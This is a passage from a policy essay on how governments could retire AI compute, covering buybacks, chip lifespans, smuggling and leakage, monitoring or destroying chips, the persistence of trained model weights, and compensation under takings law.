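Large owners could raise the price in a reverse auction by holding back some of their chips. Increases like those in the simulations of the American spectrum auction would add between $53 billion and $165 billion to a $390 billion purchase. The increase could be larger, because these five companies own a greater share of the world's chips than five owners usually hold of a fishery's licences.

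Concentration also makes an auction less necessary. A law requiring each large owner to retire the same percentage of its chips would apply to only a few companies, and none of them could profit by holding out. They would lobby against it, but the government would know which companies it had to deal with.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on cloud companies for the vast majority of their compute. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI also identifies Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a huge data centre owned by SpaceXAI. A chip buyback would therefore pay the chips' owners, while the AI companies renting them would lose the ability to train and run their models.

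A cloud company that voluntarily sells chips it has promised to a customer breaks its contract. The customer might sue, so the company would add the damages to its asking price. If a law forbids the activity instead, the contract usually ends without damages and the customer bears the loss. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Three years at that rate would come to about $120 billion, though its suppliers would save the cost of serving it.

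Outside investors own part of some data centres, and some companies have used their data centres as security for loans. The buyer would have to find out who has a claim on each site and either get the lenders' consent or repay the loans. Otherwise a lender's security could lose most of its value, as happened to New York's taxi lenders.

### Waiting for chips to wear out

A government could avoid buying chips by stopping their replacement and letting the existing ones wear out. If chips last five years and their ages are evenly spread, a fifth of the original stock wears out each year and none is left after five.

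But most AI chips are new. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year, about 85 per cent of the capacity in use at the end of 2026 would be less than two years old. If production then stopped and every chip lasted exactly five years, only the small number sold in 2022 would go out of use in 2027.

| Years after production stops | Equal ages, five-year life | Actual growth, five-year life | Actual growth, three-year life | Limit needed if efficiency triples yearly |
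|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 98% | 90% | 33% |
| 2 | 60% | 95% | 64% | 11% |
| 3 | 40% | 85% | 0% | 4% |
| 4 | 20% | 61% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

The last column shows how much of the original compute could remain in use if the government held effective compute constant. With a five-year chip life, attrition removes 5 per cent of the chips in two years, and effective compute still grows about 8.5-fold. Even an evenly aged stock would shrink too slowly to keep effective compute constant.

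Experts disagree about how long chips last. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that rapid obsolescence and physical wear give them a useful life of one to three years, although companies spread the cost over five or six in their accounts. One expert interviewed by the Californian news station KEYT expected chips to break down after about five to ten years but remain economic for only three to five. Another thought a chip could train models for 18 to 24 months and then run them for around five more years. Nvidia's finance chief said that chips it shipped six years earlier were still running at full capacity, though Nvidia benefits if customers believe its products last. An analyst quoted by Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips*, also thought older chips stay useful and don't lose value very fast.

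Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Epoch AI measured the time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last of the most advanced models trained on it, and found a median of 3.9 years. The chips remained in wide use for other work after that.

Most of the shorter estimates of chip life depend on better chips continuing to arrive. An owner replaces a working H100 because a newer chip does the same work with less electricity. If a government stopped production, owners would have no newer chip to buy and would keep old ones running until they failed. They might also make them last longer by running them more gently or repairing them more often. The five- to ten-year estimate for physical failure therefore seems the better guide. With a ten-year life, almost none of the existing stock would disappear before 2032.

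Attrition costs the government nothing. It could work over a decade or more if governments had stopped research into better algorithms, but it can't deal with a danger that is only a year or two away.

### Resale and relocation

A chip is small and valuable, and it works as well in one country as in another. If a government cancels an owner's right to use a chip but lets the owner keep it, the owner has a strong incentive to sell it abroad.

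American export controls show how hard it is to stop chips from being smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the lower end of the range is fairly well supported. Trade records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China.

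Compute can also move without anyone smuggling a chip. If one country retires its chips, its companies can rent capacity abroad, and manufacturers can send new chips to the countries where demand has risen. If a country retires *q* chips and a fraction *L* of them reappear elsewhere in this way, then

fall in world compute = *q* × (1 − *L*)

Suppose the United States buys out 10 million H100-equivalents at $26,000 each, including the sites, and foreign data centres install an extra 6 million as a result. World compute falls by only 4 million H100-equivalents, at a cost of $65,000 each. The United States has received about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so it could reduce the total more than any other country could alone. But the more it retired, the more profitable building elsewhere would become.

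MIRI's draft agreement would track chips individually to prevent leakage. Each country would have 120 days to register its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, with serial numbers where available, and would then have to update the list every 90 days. Owners would need approval to move chips and would normally have to give 14 days' notice.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents from their size and electricity use. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Chips that inspectors missed or that had already been smuggled would become more valuable as legal compute became scarcer.

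### Destroying, storing or monitoring chips

Once a government controls the chips, it can destroy them, lock them away, or let them run under supervision.

Destruction is the form of retirement that is hardest to reverse. The draft agreement would require inspectors to witness it and issue a certificate. Until they did, a broken or surplus chip would count as a working one, because an owner could otherwise declare good chips broken and sell them. Owners would also need permission to salvage parts. But destroying chips achieves little if the factories remain, because at the 2026 production rate manufacturers could replace 10 million H100-equivalents in about four or five months.

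Storage keeps the chips available in case the danger proves smaller than feared or researchers learn how to make advanced AI safe. It also leaves the chips much like latent water rights. The chips that Plan A keeps in storage, for example, would survive a breakdown of the agreement. Stored chips earn nothing, so their owners would want compensation for as long as the storage lasted and would press to have them back.

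MIRI prefers monitoring, under which large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, while inspectors checked that they ran only permitted work such as existing models. Small clusters might have to move into larger centres, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues want to keep the benefits of today's AI, and they think an agreement that leaves chips in place has a better chance politically.

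They concede that this increases the risk of breakout, in which a country abandons the agreement and tries to build superintelligence before anyone can stop it. A country with 10 million H100-equivalents, running at the speed assumed earlier, could do 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the threshold in California's law, in about three days. Training one model on that many chips across many sites would take longer. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments had dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them.

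They are optimistic that strong inspections and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough. Inspectors could notice a violation quickly, and concentrating chips in known places makes them easier to disable. But three days, or even three months, leaves governments very little time to agree that a violation has happened and act on it. Monitoring would be enough only if the other countries were ready to shut down the offender's data centres almost immediately.

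Better hardware could make monitoring easier. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand tampering by a capable government. They think engineers could then add the controls to existing chips in one or two years, if inspectors already knew where the chips were. For now, they think the only feasible options are to gather chips at declared sites or destroy them.

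Monitoring chips is also much cheaper than destroying them, since owners can still earn money from most uses. Monitoring is therefore the sensible first step for a government unsure how large the danger is. A government that expects an agreement to break down has more reason to pay for destruction, and to do so before the chips become too valuable for people to give up, as Forethought warns they might.

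### Trained models remain

When a government retires a right to pump 100 units of water, the river gains up to 100 units every year. When it retires fishing rights, the remaining fish can breed. Retiring the right to train an AI model prevents a future model but leaves existing models in place.

Carbon dioxide is a closer comparison. Cancelling an emission allowance keeps a tonne out of the air next year but doesn't remove the tonne emitted last year. Unlike that tonne, though, a model can multiply, because it is a file of numbers, called weights, that people can copy as often as they like and run on any suitable chips.

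By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using those published models. Their draft would instead limit further training of older models to 10²³ FLOP, to keep people from making them much more capable. That limit could slow improvements that need a lot of compute, but people could still improve the models in ways that need less, such as giving them better software tools.

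A model that has never left its developer's computers is easier to retire, because the government could pay the developer to delete the weights. But nobody can prove that no copy exists, and a developer or a thief could keep one on equipment that fits in a suitcase. Destroying the data centre doesn't solve this because, as Forethought points out, a country breaking an agreement could copy its weights and research elsewhere before anyone destroyed its chips, and would then have a large head start in rebuilding.

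Timing therefore matters more for AI than for water. Suppose a permit allows a training run that would produce a dangerous model. A government would have to buy the permit before the run to prevent the model, since buying it afterward would prevent only a second run. A government that had over-issued water rights could take 12 years to buy some back, as Australia did, and each purchase would still benefit the river, but buying AI permits too late might have no benefit.

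If a dangerous model is already widely available, the government would also have to retire inference capacity and pay for a much larger share of each chip's earnings.

### What the law would require governments to pay

In the United States, the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. How much the government would owe for AI compute depends heavily on whether it takes the chips or only restricts their use.

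The leading case on physical taking is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Federal rules meant to keep raisin prices up made growers hand over part of their crop, 47 per cent in one year. Marvin and Laura Horne refused, and the government fined them. The Supreme Court ruled that the government must pay when it physically takes goods, just as it must for land. If the government collected chips or took ownership of them, it would almost certainly owe the market price.

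Courts usually apply *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978) to decide whether a restriction on the use of property is a taking. The city had refused to let the owners of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it. The Supreme Court weighed the owners' loss, their reasonable expectations and the kind of government action, the same factors that later mattered in the Texas groundwater cases. It found no taking, partly because the owners could keep using the station as they always had.

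A ban on large training runs would probably survive this test because chip owners could still sell inference, which for many is already a large part of their business. Companies that bought chips after governments began discussing limits would also find it harder to claim that a limit was unexpected. A ban on all AI use would be much closer to a taking, because specialised chips have few other profitable uses.

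The law is less clear if the government orders owners to destroy their own chips. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court ruled that Virginia could order owners to cut down red cedars carrying a disease fatal to apple trees, and did not have to pay for the cedars' value. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld a Maryland ban on devices that make guns fire faster. The owners got no compensation, partly because they did not have to hand the devices to the state. A government could argue that dangerous chips are like diseased trees, but almost any chip can do harmless work, so a court might ask why monitoring wasn't enough.

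Monitoring could also raise a takings claim. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court found that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms. The Court also said that governments can generally require reasonable inspections as a condition of a permit. Keeping inspectors at a data centre for years would go beyond an ordinary inspection, so a law that made their presence a permit condition would be safer from such a claim.

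When American courts do order payment, they normally award the market value of what the government took, but not lost business profits. A compulsory purchase might therefore cost less than a voluntary auction, in which owners set their own asking prices. For compute permits, as opposed to chips, a statute could rule out compensation in advance, as Congress did for sulphur allowances.

Australia's constitution requires "just terms" when the federal government acquires property, and a person who loses something has a claim only if somebody else gains property from it. In *ICM Agriculture v Commonwealth* (2009), irrigators in New South Wales had lost much of their groundwater when the state replaced their old licences with smaller ones. The High Court rejected their claim. Most of the judges reasoned that the state had gained no property when the irrigators had to leave more water in the ground.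 On that reasoning, Australia could probably cancel permits to train AI without paying, because nobody would acquire the cancelled permits. If it collected the chips, it would have to pay, as it did when it bought back about 650,000 guns in 1996 and 1997.

MIRI's draft covers compensation only briefly. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States might use its power to take private property to gather chips into monitored sites, and it would then have to pay the owners. Their proposal would leave most chips with their owners, though, so shareholders would probably bear most of the loss from the limits on training.

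Those shareholders may not accept this, whatever the courts decide. New York's taxi drivers won help without any legal right to it. Large technology companies would get less sympathy, but they have more money and better access to officials. Forethought notes that Nvidia has lobbied successfully against American export controls on its chips, and a plan to retire those chips would threaten far more of its business.
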